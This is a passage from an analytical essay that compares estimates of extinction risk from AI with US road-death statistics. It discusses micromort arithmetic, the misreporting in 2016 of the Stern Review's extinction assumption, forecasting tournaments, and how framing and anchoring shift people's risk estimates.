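3. The chance of dying in one year is 1 − 0.9895 = 0.0105, or about 1.05%.
4. That is about 10,500 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) a year.

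NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 road deaths in the first half of 2026, down from 17,175 in the first half of 2025. Replacing the earlier figure with the later one in the 2025 projection gives about 36,200 deaths in the twelve months to June 2026. Divided by 340 million people, that is about 107 micromorts.

By Hubinger's estimate, AI is about 98 times as likely as a road crash to kill an average American in a given year.

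Comparing risks over different lengths of time can produce very different answers from the same numbers. The ten-year AI risk of 10% is about 940 times one year of road risk. But one year of AI risk is only 1.2 times the road risk over an 80-year lifetime, which is about 0.85%, and that makes AI look about as dangerous as driving.

The choice of AI estimate matters even more than the window. Righetti's modelled increase of 12,000 deaths a year, spread over the world's population, is about 1.5 micromorts per person, roughly an average American's risk of dying on the road in five days. Hubinger's figure is about 7,000 times larger. Both could be right, because Righetti modelled one kind of attack and Hubinger judged the chance of extinction from AI in general. A comparison of "AI risk" with driving is therefore unclear unless the speaker says which estimate it uses.

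### When the risk falls in a few years

The calculation assumes that AI is equally dangerous in each of the ten years. A steady risk is a reasonable approximation for roads, where NHTSA's yearly death totals from 2014 to 2025 all lie between 32,744 and 43,230. There is no such record for AI, and the danger could be concentrated in the few years when systems first become powerful enough to take over.

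| When the 10% risk occurs | AI micromorts in each dangerous year | Compared with roads in that year | Compared with roads over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 10,500 | 98 times | 94 times |
| Evenly over three years | 34,500 | 324 times | 94 times |
| In a single year | 100,000 | about 940 times | 94 times |

The yearly comparison differs between rows, although the comparison over the whole decade is the same in each. If the danger lasts three years, AI is 324 times as dangerous as driving in those years and poses no danger in the other seven. In one of the safe years, a sceptic could therefore be right that driving is the greater risk that year, even though an advocate would also be right that AI is far more dangerous over the decade.

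It is usually better to compare risks over the whole period that an estimate covers. A yearly figure for AI is an average, calculated by assuming that the risk stays the same each year. Hubinger, for example, gave a figure for a decade and may not think that the risk next year is 1.05%.

### Two people of different ages

The same AI risk can be the most likely cause of death for one person but not for another. Recent death rates imply that a 25-year-old American has roughly a 1.5% chance of dying from causes other than AI in the next ten years, while a 75-year-old has roughly a 35% chance.

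If the AI risk is 10%, the 25-year-old is more than six times as likely to die from AI as from all other causes combined. The 75-year-old is less than a third as likely to die from AI as from all other causes combined. AI could still narrowly be the most likely single cause, because a disease that accounts for a quarter of that person's other risk would have about a 9% chance of killing them.

If the AI risk is 2% instead, AI is still the most likely cause of death for the 25-year-old, even if a single other cause accounts for half of the 1.5%. For the 75-year-old, it is far behind heart disease. Christiano's claim about "most people in this room" therefore depends partly on how old the people in the room are.

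The timing of the AI risk also matters more for older people. If the whole risk falls near the end of the decade, perhaps a quarter of 75-year-olds will have died of something else by then, so their risk from AI is about 7.5% rather than 10%. Almost all 25-year-olds will still be alive, so their risk stays close to 10%.

### Risks a person can reduce

Road risk averages 107 micromorts, but it also varies widely by driver and location. Speeding was a factor in 29% of road deaths in 2024, according to Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*, and young, impaired and unbelted drivers are especially common in fatal speeding crashes. NHTSA estimates that Mississippi's death rate per mile in the first quarter of 2026 was more than three times Minnesota's.

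Suppose a careful driver has half the average road risk, or about 53 micromorts a year. Hubinger's estimate of AI risk is 98 times the average road risk but nearly 200 times this driver's, even though the AI risk is the same. The ratio would be much lower for someone who drives drunk every weekend. Personal advice should therefore compare AI risk with the person's own road risk, not the national average.

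Extinction from AI is different because everyone shares the same risk and nobody can reduce only their own. A person can put on a seatbelt, but can't do much alone about how companies build AI. So even if AI is the most likely thing to kill someone, worrying about it may not be the best way for that person to live longer. The pseudonymous writer accepted this, and said his 3.7% estimate probably wasn't enough of a selfish reason to work on AI safety.

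If people acted together to cut everyone's risk by 53 micromorts a year, the same reduction the careful driver achieves alone, they would save about 435,000 lives a year worldwide in expectation. They would need to reduce the yearly chance of extinction by only 0.0053 percentage points.

Leigh's 2026 lecture cites a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones of how much a society should pay to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. In some versions, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. In the main version based on self-interest, the figure is above 8%. This is a strong argument for comparing risks to a person's own life, since a person can support spending a lot on reducing AI risk without holding any particular view about future people.

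The usual price of a micromort can't be used to set the amount, though. At the US government value of $8.75 million per death prevented, one micromort is worth $8.75. Removing an average American's road risk for a year would be worth about $930, and removing the AI risk Hubinger estimates would be worth about $92,000, roughly America's yearly output per person. Economists derive these values from what people pay to avoid small risks, and people couldn't pay at the same rate to avoid one this large.

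## Counted deaths and judged probabilities

Some critics think judged probabilities, such as Hubinger's 10%, shouldn't be put on the same scale as observed frequencies, such as road risk. A 2016 comparison that many news outlets repeated shows how easily people can mistake an assumption for an estimate.

### The extinction risk that nobody had estimated

The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year when weighing future benefits. Economists often count a benefit for less simply because it comes later. The Stern Review rejected that practice on ethical grounds, but gave less weight to future benefits because there might be nobody left to enjoy them. At 0.1% a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of the same benefit today.

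This assumption of a 0.1% annual extinction risk kept the economic model workable, but it oddly implies that humanity has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years.

Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) repeated the number in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by the Global Priorities Project and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the report's main text said the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which was misleading but arguably true. A full-page pull-quote then called the number an "estimate" and said that, if it was correct, an extinction event was over five times more likely than a car crash to kill a typical person.

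Robinson Meyer covered the report for The Atlantic in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* on 29 April 2016. The subtitle repeated the claim about car crashes but omitted the words "if this estimate is correct". In the article, Meyer wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk.

A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that Stern had never offered the 0.1% as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project accepted the point in an erratum that linked to the critique. The Atlantic changed its text and explained in a note that the earlier version had presented a modelling assumption as "a vetted scholarly estimate". Sandman noticed that the note misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance", which is 1%, ten times too high.

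Other outlets introduced new errors. Geier's *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Fortune, 2016) converted a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash to 1.2%, when it is 0.83%. Newser's *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash* raised "five times" to "nearly 12 times". It also defined a human extinction event as one that kills at least 10% of people, although the 0.1% figure referred to everyone dying.

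The next table uses Stern's 0.1% and the report's yearly car-crash risk of 1 in 9,395 to show where the different multiples come from.

| Periods compared | Extinction | Car crash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of each | 0.1% | 0.0106% | 9.4 |
| 43 years of each | 4.2% | 0.46% | 9.2 |
| 80 years of each | 7.7% | 0.85% | 9.1 |
| A century of extinction risk, a lifetime of driving | 9.5% | 0.83% | 11.4 |
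| The same, with Fortune's 1.2% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 7.9 |

"More than five times" was therefore an understatement, if one accepts the 0.1%. Newser's higher figure came from comparing one risk over a century with the other over a lifetime.

The statistician Salil Mehta objected to that mismatch at the time in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* (2016), pointing out that the average living American has about 43 years left, not 100. The objection is right, but as with Leigh's comparison, it barely affects the ratio. Mehta also cut the extinction risk to a fifth of its original value, partly by arguing that rare events become more likely as the century goes on, and concluded that the two risks were equal. But a steady yearly risk doesn't rise over time, and a fifth of 0.1% is 0.02%, which is still about twice the car-crash risk.

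Nobody had estimated the 0.1%, which was a bigger problem than the arithmetic. If the Stern Review had assumed 0.01% instead, its weight for a benefit 100 years away would have risen only from 90% to 99%, but extinction would have seemed slightly less likely than a fatal car crash.

The comparison kept spreading after the correction. In July 2016 an article from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, still compared Stern's 0.1% with car deaths, though it correctly gave the lifetime driving risk as 0.8%. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* said that a fatal car crash was "at least 9.5 times" less likely than death in an extinction event.

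Sandman compares this with a 2004 episode in which a health economist at the CDC fed assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer program. The program returned 2 million to 7.4 million deaths, and journalists reported the result as the agency's prediction.

Sandman also thinks the main argument of the 2016 report still holds. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its authors, had told Meyer that people wear seat belts although any single drive is very unlikely to end in a crash, and that society should prepare for unlikely catastrophes in the same way. That argument only requires the chance of catastrophe to be high enough to justify some precautions, while the claim "five times as likely" requires a numerical estimate.

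### The argument against comparing them

In 2016 the number wasn't anybody's estimate. Hubinger's 10% is at least what Hubinger believes, so it takes a broader argument to rule it out. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk made one a few days after Hubinger's post. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and draws on an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Put together, their case runs roughly like this:

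1. A probability is trustworthy if it comes from counting similar events, from a well-tested theory, or from people who have been right about such things before.
2. AI has never caused human extinction, so there is nothing to count.
3. No tested theory can fill the gap, as physics does for a weather forecast.
4. AI experts have no record of forecasting such events well.
5. Averaging many unsupported guesses only produces another unsupported guess.
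6. A p(doom) therefore lacks the support that a road death rate has, and governments shouldn't base policy on it.

The second step is plainly true. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, makes a similar point about extinction from any cause, which would require events that have been very rare or have never happened. Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction.

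Estimates based on counts can also be imprecise when there are few events to count. According to Meyer, experts can confirm only two events in the past 2,000 years that killed more than 10% of the world's population, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. That works out to 0.1% a year, which matches Stern's assumption by coincidence. But with only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.36% a year, even if medieval plagues are a fair guide to the present. NHTSA's count is precise because it includes tens of thousands of deaths a year.

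The third step is also mostly right. Researchers do build models of AI catastrophe, such as the one in the Carlsmith report that the 23-year-old used to calculate his own risk. These models split the question into stages, such as whether anyone builds very powerful AI and whether people lose control of it, and multiply the probabilities. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but each probability is still somebody's judgement.

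For the fourth step, Shendruk quotes a survey of thousands of AI researchers. The survey's organisers warned that such experts "are not accurate forecasters" across the questions they asked. Shendruk concludes that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's. The warning doesn't support that conclusion, since experts can forecast badly and still do better than people who know nothing about AI.

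The fifth step is partly right, because averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, such as one forecaster's pessimism, but not errors that everyone shares. People who chose to work on AI risk may well share some errors.

The conclusion is the hardest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to accept in full. They note that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible, but there are no past invasions to count, just as there are no past AI extinctions, so ignoring the risk means judging that it is very low. A government that refuses to estimate the probability of AI extinction still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and that decision will reflect some view of how likely it is.

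Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that work across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is good advice where such policies exist, but it doesn't help with costly measures such as a long pause in AI development, which might be worth it if the risk is 10% but absurd if it is one in a million. Uncertainty about the risk is also no reason to assume it is low, because the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that it is close to zero.

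Shendruk would rather people looked at harms AI is causing now, and cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports. The cases include a self-driving car that struck a child and a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The reports have an advantage over forecasts because they describe events that have happened. But people submit them by hand, mostly about cases that are already public, and Shendruk calls the data "very imprecise". A rising count could mean more harm, more reporting, or both.

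Shendruk also misstates Hubinger's 10% estimate, giving the deadline as 2030 when Hubinger said "within the next decade". A 10% chance within about four years is a considerably more extreme claim.

### Two replies

In 2022, a reader raised the same objection to the 23-year-old's estimates that he had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI over 30 years and a 5.3% chance of dying from everything else. The reader pointed out that the 5.3% came from counting real deaths, while the 3.7% was a guess about something that had never happened, and called it misleading to chart them together.

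His first reply was that life tables also involve extrapolation. Using them for the next 30 years assumes that death rates stay the same, which leaves out medical progress, a much worse pandemic and a nuclear war. In his view, counted and judged numbers lie on a continuum.

His second reply was that an uncertain number need not be biased in either direction. If he knew that 3.7% was too high, he would lower it until he no longer expected it to be too high or too low. He could then compare it with a more certain number, as long as both measured the same thing, in this case his chance of dying by 2052. He argued that governments need to be able to compare nuclear war with everyday dangers in this way.

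The first reply is right in principle, but the two numbers are very far apart on his continuum. The table shows how AI's share of his total risk changes if each number is wrong by a plausible amount. The 30% error for ordinary deaths is an illustration, and it is larger than the likely error in a large, peaceful country.

| Change | AI | Everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
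| Other deaths 30% lower | 3.7% | 3.7% | 50% |
| Other deaths 30% higher | 3.7% | 6.9% | 35% |
| AI risk ten times lower | 0.37% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| AI risk ten times higher | 37% | 5.3% | 87% |

Another reader suggested the tenfold margin of error, but thought it "insanely small for something this speculative". That reader argued that with a range from 6.5% to 87%, nobody could say that AI was the writer's most likely reason to die young.

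The second reply is also sound, but it assumes that the writer corrected for every bias he knew about, and he admitted that he hadn't. He wrote that his numbers might be biased well upwards, because nearly everyone who had seriously estimated AI risk already took it seriously, but he also thought they were too low. Carlsmith soon more than doubled his own estimate of the risk, and doubling the 3.7% would raise AI's share from 41% to 58%.

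### What a range around a probability means

The writer resisted adding error bars and asked what they would describe. A range around a road death rate has a clear meaning because there is a true rate that better records would reveal. But AI will either kill him by 2052 or it won't, so there is no true 3.7% to measure.

One sensible reading is that the range shows how far the estimate might move if people learned more. Suppose researchers could settle how controllable advanced AI is. They would have a 10 in 11 chance of finding it fairly safe, which would leave him a 0.37% risk, and a 1 in 11 chance of finding it very dangerous, which would leave him a 37% risk. His risk today is the weighted average, (10 × 0.37% + 1 × 37%) ÷ 11 = 3.7%.

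The average is enough for a decision he has to make today, such as how much to pay for a measure that would eliminate the risk. But it describes neither of the situations he might be in. He is probably in the safer one, where AI makes up only 6.5% of his risk. For this reason, Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by factors of ten or more. Bates's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to show the whole distribution.

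The range also matters for deciding what to do first. If a few years of research could move the 3.7% estimate to 0.37% or 37%, that research is worth a lot. There is much less to gain from studying a road death rate already known to within a few per cent.

### Experts and superforecasters

Few studies have examined how far informed people disagree about AI extinction as thoroughly as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the 169 participants were either experts in fields related to existential risk or superforecasters, whose records of accuracy covered only short periods. They wrote out their reasons, debated in teams and revised their answers. The long-range questions could not be scored until 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants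 for predicting other forecasters' answers.

| Chance of extinction from AI | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| By 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| By 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and the gap is much wider for the earlier dates. Individuals disagreed even more, with the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

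Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

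Comparing AI with driving is difficult because the experts and the superforecasters, who both have good claims to be taken seriously, disagree about which risk is larger. At the current yearly rate, an average American's chance of dying on the road over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 would be about 0.83%. The experts' estimate of 3% for AI is 3.6 times that figure, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is less than half of it.

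### Which group has forecast AI better

One way to choose between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates is to compare the two groups' accuracy so far. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall.

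But those questions covered several kinds of risk, and the superforecasters were far off on some questions about AI progress. Their median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. They also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably cost around $60 million to train.

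These misses are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' very low numbers for 2030 and 2050, which partly reflected a belief that powerful AI was a long way off. They are weaker evidence against the 2100 estimate, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The superforecasters raised their 2100 estimate when they assumed powerful AI by 2070, but only to about 1%, well below the experts' 3%.

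Newer forecasts show the same split over extinction. In a survey published in August 2025, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.15% for an AI catastrophe of this kind by 2100, although the organisers had asked for an intuitive impression, not a detailed forecast. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for those working on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100. They were much more worried than the experts of 2022, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on it.

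The two sides are closer on smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June. Both groups thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. The institute also asked about different speeds of AI progress, which helps to identify how much risk rapid progress adds. Many of these questions will have answers well before 2050, and each answer will show whose judgement about AI harm deserves more trust, although there will be no such feedback on extinction.

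### When a ranking survives

A ranking of two risks is reliable if the gap between them is larger than the likely error in either number. The errors in American road statistics are tiny compared with those in estimates of AI catastrophe, so the reliability of the ranking depends almost entirely on the AI estimate.

| AI estimate | Period | Chance of dying from AI | Chance of dying on US roads | AI compared with roads |
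|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 10 years | more than 10% | 0.11% | more than 94 times |
| Summit respondents, 2026 | To 2100 | 25% | 0.79% | 32 times |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | To 2100 | 3% | 0.83% | 3.6 times |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.83% | 0.46 times |
| Righetti's model with AI, top of range | 1 year | 0.0037% | 0.0107% | 0.35 times |

Hubinger's estimate would have to be about 94 times too high before driving became the greater danger, so a tenfold error wouldn't change the ranking. However, informed estimates vary enough to reverse it. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.03% by 2050 is a tenth of the road risk over the same years. Their record on AI progress is a reason to discount that figure, but someone who still trusts it will rank driving as more dangerous.

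The tournament's medians for 2100 can't support a ranking either way, because an error of less than fourfold would reverse the experts' ranking and an error of just over twofold would reverse the superforecasters' ranking. The young man's 41% can't support one either, because AI would overtake all his other causes of death combined if his estimate of AI risk were 1.4 times higher.

Righetti's model supports the opposite ranking. Even at 305,000 deaths a year, the top of the model's middle 90% of results, an average person's risk of dying in a lone wolf's epidemic is about a third of an average American's risk of dying on the road. The model doesn't cover other dangers from AI, and its assumptions could be wrong.

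People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still use the comparison by working out the break-even point. Over ten years, AI is a greater danger to an average American than the roads are if its chance of killing everyone is above about 0.11%, or 1 in 930. Someone who finds Hubinger's 10% absurd can more usefully ask whether the chance is below 1 in 930.

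## How a comparison changes what people think

Asking people whether the chance that AI kills everyone is above 1 in 930, the break-even point with American road deaths, may change the estimate they give. Many people have no settled estimate of such a risk and make one up when asked, so the format of the question and any numbers in it can have a very large effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as part of its 2022 tournament project. When asked for percentages, respondents gave median answers of a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. The 2% falls between the tournament's medians for superforecasters and AI experts.

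In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first listed the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Risk by 2100 | Median percentage | Same number as odds | Median in the "1 in X" survey | Shift |
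|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

The two AI answers lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI is more dangerous than driving. An average American has about a 0.83% chance of dying on the road by 2100. If the risk from AI is 2%, AI is more than twice as dangerous as the roads, but if it is 1 in 30 million, the roads are about 250,000 times as dangerous as AI. Worldwide, a 2% risk means about 2.1 million expected deaths a year until 2100, nearly twice the number of people killed on the roads, while a risk of 1 in 30 million means three or four a year.

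Very few respondents probably believed both numbers. Many may have thought that extinction was very unlikely and picked a number that seemed to express that in the format they were using. Five per cent is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100, but it is far higher than the risk from lightning.

The estimates changed much less relative to each other. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people may have a steadier sense of how one extinction risk compares with another than of how large either is.

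Other surveys have produced similar percentages, but if asking for percentages pushes people's answers upwards, these surveys will have the same error. In *public opinion about existential risk*, an online study of 395 Americans, the median estimates of the chance of extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. Respondents were fairly confident in their answers, and the last two estimates are roughly consistent, since a constant 5% risk per century compounds to 23% over five centuries.

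### Separating the format from the examples

The follow-up survey replaced percentages with odds and also showed people examples, some of them extremely rare. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought the examples mattered more. Another thought odds alone would have much the same effect, because people usually associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections.

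An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning people to six versions of the question.

| | No examples | Rare examples, such as lightning | Common examples, such as rolling a five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Original survey | Untested | Untested |
| "1 in X" | Untested | Follow-up survey | Untested |

If people answering in percentages also gave much lower estimates after seeing rare examples, the examples would be responsible for the drop. If people who saw no examples still wrote "1 in 15 million", the odds format would be responsible. Showing people common examples would test whether a different list could raise the estimates again. One reader's proposed list of common examples included the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, which the reader put at 1 in 100, so this version would also test a comparison with road deaths.

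The examples may have affected the existing answers, since the median for extinction from any cause, 1 in 15 million, is close to the 1 in 10 million in the newborn president example. This could be a coincidence, and no published study appears to have run the full experiment on extinction questions. In late 2025 a co-author of a report on the institute's standing expert panel, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the panel's surveys were including tests of how question framing affects answers.

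It also isn't clear how much of this applies to experts. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. A reader replied that the effect could be far smaller and still matter. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' median for AI extinction only a thousandfold, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

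There is some evidence that wording also affects experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that gave each AI researcher one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about "future AI advances" and 10% when it asked about human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. This difference is much smaller than the 600,000-fold one, however, and none of the questions used odds or reference events.

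Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, has said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He thinks the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low, but that they are still useful for comparing groups.

### How a road toll can act as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. In the best-known demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people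 for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes, and gave each person one true figure as a guide. Some were told that about 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. The people who got the road figure generally made higher estimates for the other causes.

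Mentioning road deaths to make AI look less dangerous may backfire. Someone who would have guessed that AI will kill a few hundred people a year may give a higher number after hearing that cars kill 36,640. But someone about to put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% might give a lower figure after hearing that the yearly risk of dying on the road is 1 in 9,300.

The same problem affects a method the institute has considered for measuring very small probabilities. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggests giving forecasters a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and asking whether their own estimate is higher or lower. Tversky and Kahneman used their wheel in the same way. The method could still be useful if different people started from different values, some from the odds of a coin flip and others from the risk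 of a lightning strike. If their final answers were similar, the estimate would be fairly stable. If not, the gap would show how much the anchor had influenced them.

Morris also points out that people tend to treat a very small probability as zero until someone makes them think about it, and then overestimate it. On this view, any question about AI extinction may raise some people's estimates, whatever comparison comes with it.

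### Deaths out of how many?

People also tend to focus on the number of deaths and pay too little attention to the number of people at risk. In *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Kimihiko Yamagishi asked people to rate how risky various causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is almost twice as high.

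People can make this mistake even when they know better. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (1994), Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse, but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

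The usual comparisons give gun and road deaths as large counts, without the size of the population. "Guns kill 44,447 Americans a year" sounds worse than "guns kill 13 in every 100,000 Americans a year", and a speaker can use whichever suits the argument. A fair comparison would give both risks as counts or both as rates.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing "1 in X" risks with different values of X, because some readers take the bigger number for the bigger risk. In 2024, an average American had a 1 in 8,700 chance of dying on the road and a 1 in 7,600 chance of dying from a gun injury. A hurried reader could conclude that roads were more dangerous, but that mistake is harder to make with rates of 11.5 and 13.1 per 100,000. The article recommends giving a number in more than one format, such as "a 5% chance, or five people in every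 hundred". This would have been sensible in the extinction survey too, because respondents could have seen that their 5% was the same as 1 in 20.

Giving the probability of each cause of a risk can make the risk seem smaller. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) ran thirteen experiments in which some people learned only the total probability of an outcome, while others also learned the probability of each cause. The second group thought the outcome less likely, even though the researchers had told them the correct total. Each cause has a lower probability than the total, and those low numbers seem to affect how people judge the total.

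Breaking a risk into its causes could easily affect AI comparisons. Suppose a speaker puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, made up of 4% from loss of control, 3% from engineered pandemics and 3% from war (all invented numbers). This breakdown is more informative than the total alone, but may leave the audience less worried. If the speaker then gives American gun deaths as a single figure, without separating suicides and homicides, the difference in presentation may make guns seem more worrying relative to AI.

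### One trip or a lifetime

Changing the period over which a risk is measured can change people's attitudes as well as the number. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), when most American drivers didn't wear seat belts. The chance of dying on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which seems too small to make wearing a seat belt worth the trouble. But someone who makes 40,000 trips over 50 years has roughly a 1% chance of dying in a crash.

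The researchers told students either the risk of a single car trip or the risk over a lifetime of car trips. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% said they expected to wear seat belts more, while fewer than 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures said they would change their use. Support for making protection compulsory was also higher in the lifetime group, at 78% compared with 54% in the single-trip group. The researchers did not observe whether the students' seat belt use changed.

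Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found a similar effect for floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006). People who read about the risk over 30 years saw more danger than people who read about the equivalent risk over one year.

The same choice applies to Hubinger's estimate, which is about 1 in 35,000 a day when spread evenly over the decade. A speaker who wants to reassure people could truthfully say that, on this estimate, humanity will almost certainly survive until tomorrow. Slovic and colleagues would presumably object that people used the same reasoning to decide against wearing seat belts.

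A longer time window can mislead. When someone compares ten years of AI risk with one year of road risk, the figures cover different periods, and the longer period also makes AI feel more serious. Using ten years for both largely avoids this.

### When a comparison helps

People are often badly wrong about familiar dangers too, so they wouldn't necessarily be better off without comparisons. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, described in Yudkowsky (2008), participants greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and they wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. Someone with beliefs like these won't learn much from hearing that AI is "more dangerous than guns" unless the speaker also says how many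 people guns kill.

The public may be making similar errors about AI. In its 2026 panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public gave this a 35% chance, far below the 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters. In the other survey, the college graduates gave extinction from AI a 2% chance, about five times the superforecasters' median. The two surveys had different respondents and nobody knows the right answers, but the results are consistent with the public overestimating the rarest outcomes and underestimating the more likely ones.

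The best evidence that comparisons improve understanding comes from *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, by Pablo Barrio, Daniel Goldstein and Jake Hofman (2016). They took measurements from news articles and had online workers write short sentences to put each one in perspective. Some sentences used a ratio or a rank, while others changed the unit, for example from a national total to an amount per person.

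Barrio and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants. Some participants saw the numbers with these sentences, and others saw them without. The experiments tested whether people could remember a number they had read, estimate one they hadn't, and spot one that the researchers had altered. Participants who saw the sentences did substantially better on all three tasks.

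Hofman and Goldstein's follow-up with Christopher Riederer, *To Put That in Perspective* (2018), used over 1,000 participants to study what makes a good comparison between a number and something familiar. One of its examples compares 695,000 square kilometres to the size of Texas. The benefits of such comparisons were still measurable six weeks later.

Readers who know that an American's lifetime risk of dying on the roads is a little under 1% have some chance of noticing when a news outlet changes it to 1.2%, as Fortune did in 2016. Readers who learn that Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is about 94 times an American's road risk over the same period will at least understand how extreme the claim is.

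Barrio and colleagues worked with numbers that had a correct value, such as a country's area, which a reader could remember correctly. For a p(doom), the equivalent benefit is remembering that Hubinger said 10% and understanding how large 10% is. A comparison can't show whether the estimate is right. It could even do harm if an easily remembered sentence makes a guess seem as reliable as the road statistics next to it.

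### Dividing money between extinction risks

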